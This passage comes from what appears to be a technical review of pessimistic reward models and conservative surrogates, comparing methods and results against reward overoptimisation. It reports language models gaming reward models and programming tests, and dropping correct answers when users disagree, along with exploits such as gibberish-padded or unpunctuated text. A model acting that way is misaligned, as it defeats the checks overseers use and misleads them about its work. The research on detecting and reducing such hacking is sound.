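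$$\min_S\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}[S(z_{\text{best}})]-\mathbb{E}[S(z_{\text{ordinary}})]\Big)+L(S)$$

L is the usual loss for predicting which answer people preferred, and α was 0.1. They tested the result on summarising online posts with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They used a larger model to measure how often the smaller model's summaries beat human ones.

| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate | KL | Without: win rate | KL |
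|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, optimising the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, but optimising the pessimistic one did not. This is strong evidence that the pessimistic training removed most of the exploitable errors, at least for this optimiser. It also illustrates why a large KL isn't proof of drift. But the gain over current practice is small, since an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty already reached 40.2%. Using both safeguards was worse than using either alone, which suggests too much pessimism. The best evidence of a gain comes from a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the researchers could compute M exactly. The pessimistic reward model reached 98.3% on this task, against 91.8% for the ordinary one with a KL penalty.

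In best-of-n sampling, the pessimistic reward model led by 9.8 points when choosing from 16 answers but by only 2.6 when choosing from 128. Overoptimisation had not yet started with the ordinary reward model at 128 answers, so pessimism had less to prevent.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the pessimistic method's reward can fall short of that of any best-of-n strategy that the data cover. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward, and the bound is loose. For example, with rewards between −3 and 3, 100,000 comparisons, a coverage term of 1 and a logarithmic term for network size of only 10, the bound is 5.4, while the largest possible shortfall is 6.

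Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model by reinforcement learning to find answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. This is a much more intensive search than sampling from an ordinary model. They keep the most extreme cases, label each as worse than an ordinary answer, add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this process, the search no longer succeeded.

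Human judges confirmed that between 79% and 100% of the attacks succeeded against three of the strongest public reward models of the time. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third, which had 340 billion parameters, to text without punctuation.

The language model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual when optimised against the retrained reward models. Its peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The procedure took 672 processor-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, probably because the attacks resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

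The labels for these pairs come from the second reward model rather than a person, so the method can't find errors that both reward models make. If the second model is wrong about a good answer, training teaches the first to reject it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested how much this matters. They train an attacking model against a detector that reads the reward model's internal features, and both improve together. The trained detector then scales down the reward for suspicious answers. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. "Gives in" means that the model drops a correct answer when the user disagrees, and "games tests" means that it exploits a programming test instead of solving the problem.

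| Training | Gives in | Games tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the new attacks | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Detector scales down the reward | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Bukharin and colleagues' method beat the ensemble by only 2 to 4 points. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to biases that both reward models learned from the same data. Even with the best method, gaming was still nearly five times its original rate.

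The detector multiplies the reward by a number between 0 and 1, which lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one. For example, a suspicious answer with a reward of −2 and a multiplier of 0.1 ends up at −0.2. Reward models have no natural zero, so the rewards need to be shifted above zero before they are multiplied.

Training against one attack often gives little protection against another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited answers that people had rejected until a reward model preferred them to the chosen answers. Combining four kinds of adversarial training reduced the success rate of random typing errors and word swaps from 93% to 63%, and that of word swaps guided by the reward model's gradient from 95% to 65%. But swaps proposed by another language model, which look more natural and were not included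 in the training, still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%. No method was fully robust to any of the attacks.

Most of their penalties have a form that could also be used in COMs. The loss is the square of max(0, S(z′) − S(z)), where z′ is the altered version of answer z. It is zero once the alteration no longer raises the score, so it doesn't keep pushing S down as a fixed α does. However, it works only because random edits almost never improve an answer, whereas a design found by gradient ascent may well be a real improvement.

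When Tamber and colleagues used the hardened reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter language model, a judge preferred its outputs in about 46% of comparisons and those of a model trained with an ordinary reward model in about 43%, with the rest ties. With a stronger KL penalty, the split was 46% to 39 or 40%. The models trained with hardened reward models also stayed closer to the starting model in KL divergence. The gain is statistically significant but modest for so much extra training, and without a true score to track during the run, it's uncertain how much of the gain comes from less reward hacking.

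### Conservatism in the model instead of the surrogate

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (June 2026) report that more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking later. They trained a language model directly on preference pairs, using a method whose setting β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. They then optimised each resulting model against an ordinary ensemble of three reward models, and measured the true score as accuracy on school mathematics problems. β restricts the model that writes the answers, and they did not train S, the ensemble, to be pessimistic. So although the result seems to contradict the findings above, the experiment does not directly test COMs or pessimistic reward models.

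Their measure of damage adds up the gap between the surrogate's score and the true score over the run, counting only the times when the surrogate's score is higher. It was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.0 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

The evidence for a general effect is weak because it comes from three settings and one family of models. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with p below 0.05, but three results fall in a predicted order by chance one time in six. The strength of the penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the runs differed in more than their offline training.

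The damage measure is also fragile. Each score is divided by its value at the start of the run, and in the run with the lowest β the gap reached about −3 million. The most likely reason is that accuracy started at zero, which makes any later accuracy look enormous. Negative gaps don't count towards damage, so this run would show little damage even if its surrogate had drifted.

The measurements also do not support the proposed explanation, which is that conservative training makes answers less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' data. Entropy, used to measure variety, was almost the same at all three settings, and the more conservative models wrote answers closer to the data. The proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with β, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support.

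The paper still sensibly warns that starting close to the data doesn't guarantee safety once optimisation begins, because the outcome then depends on S. A team that runs reinforcement learning after a cautious offline stage needs the same checks as any other.

### Choosing a penalty without M

The strength of the penalty matters a great deal, but offline nobody can tune it by trying several values and comparing the resulting M. The defaults for COMs partly avoid this problem, but Trabucco and colleagues examined the effect of c on benchmarks where they could compute M, so the defaults draw on information from those tasks and may not suit a new one. Their account of c is also puzzling, because they report that larger values made optimisation more stable, yet a larger c allows a larger gap and so a less conservative surrogate.

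Another way to choose the penalty strength α is to hold out the best recorded designs, fit S to the rest, and pick the α that makes S score the held-out designs correctly. In the one-dimensional example, a line fitted to the data from z = 0 to 0.3 gives 0.87 at z = 0.5, where M is known to be 0.75. Penalising the line at z = 0.5 with α = 0.007 corrects this error. But with the full data and the search at z = 1, the same α gives S(1) = 1.35, which is closer to the true value of 1.00 than the unpenalised 1.54 but still much too high. An α chosen this way is suited to moves about as far from the fitted data as the held-out designs were. A longer move needs a stronger penalty or, more safely, a stricter limit on the number of steps.

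Dao and colleagues also found a way to choose their settings from recorded data alone, and it gave the same values as a search that used the true metric M. This is encouraging, but again they could confirm the match only on tasks where M was available.

A team can also apply pessimism after the optimisation instead of during it. *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) lets an ordinary surrogate propose candidates, then computes a lower limit for each one from the surrogate's past errors, giving more weight to errors on designs like those the optimiser selects. It accepts only candidates whose lower limit is above the target. In its test problem, the data end at z = 1.5, where M is 1.40. M rises to 1.71 near z = 1.85 and drops to 0.42 near z = 2.58. The surrogate rates both of these unfamiliar regions highly, so a blanket penalty strong enough to rule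 out the second may also rule out the first. The lower limits still depend on having past errors from somewhat similar designs.

A simple limit on distance from the data is sometimes enough. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025), the researchers considered a conservative surrogate but instead rejected any wing whose distance to its 20 nearest neighbours in the data exceeded a fixed threshold. They then ran 60 external tests on the chosen wings to check whether the limit was strict enough.

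A conservative surrogate needs such a test too, and the result is easier to interpret because the surrogate should score the final designs no higher than M does on average. Even a small batch of measurements at the end can therefore show that the penalty was too weak. In the example with α = 0.02, a design at z = 1 passes, with S and M both at about 1.00, while a design at z = 1.5 fails, with S at 1.39 and M at 0.75. If S is far below M, the penalty was probably too strong and the next run can go further.

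A final test isn't enough for reward models. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats robust reward learning as a game in which one side looks for the reward model's largest errors and the other corrects them. When the true reward is a human judgement, neither side can compute those errors. The proposed algorithm therefore collects new human feedback in every round, so it needs the measurements that offline training was meant to avoid.
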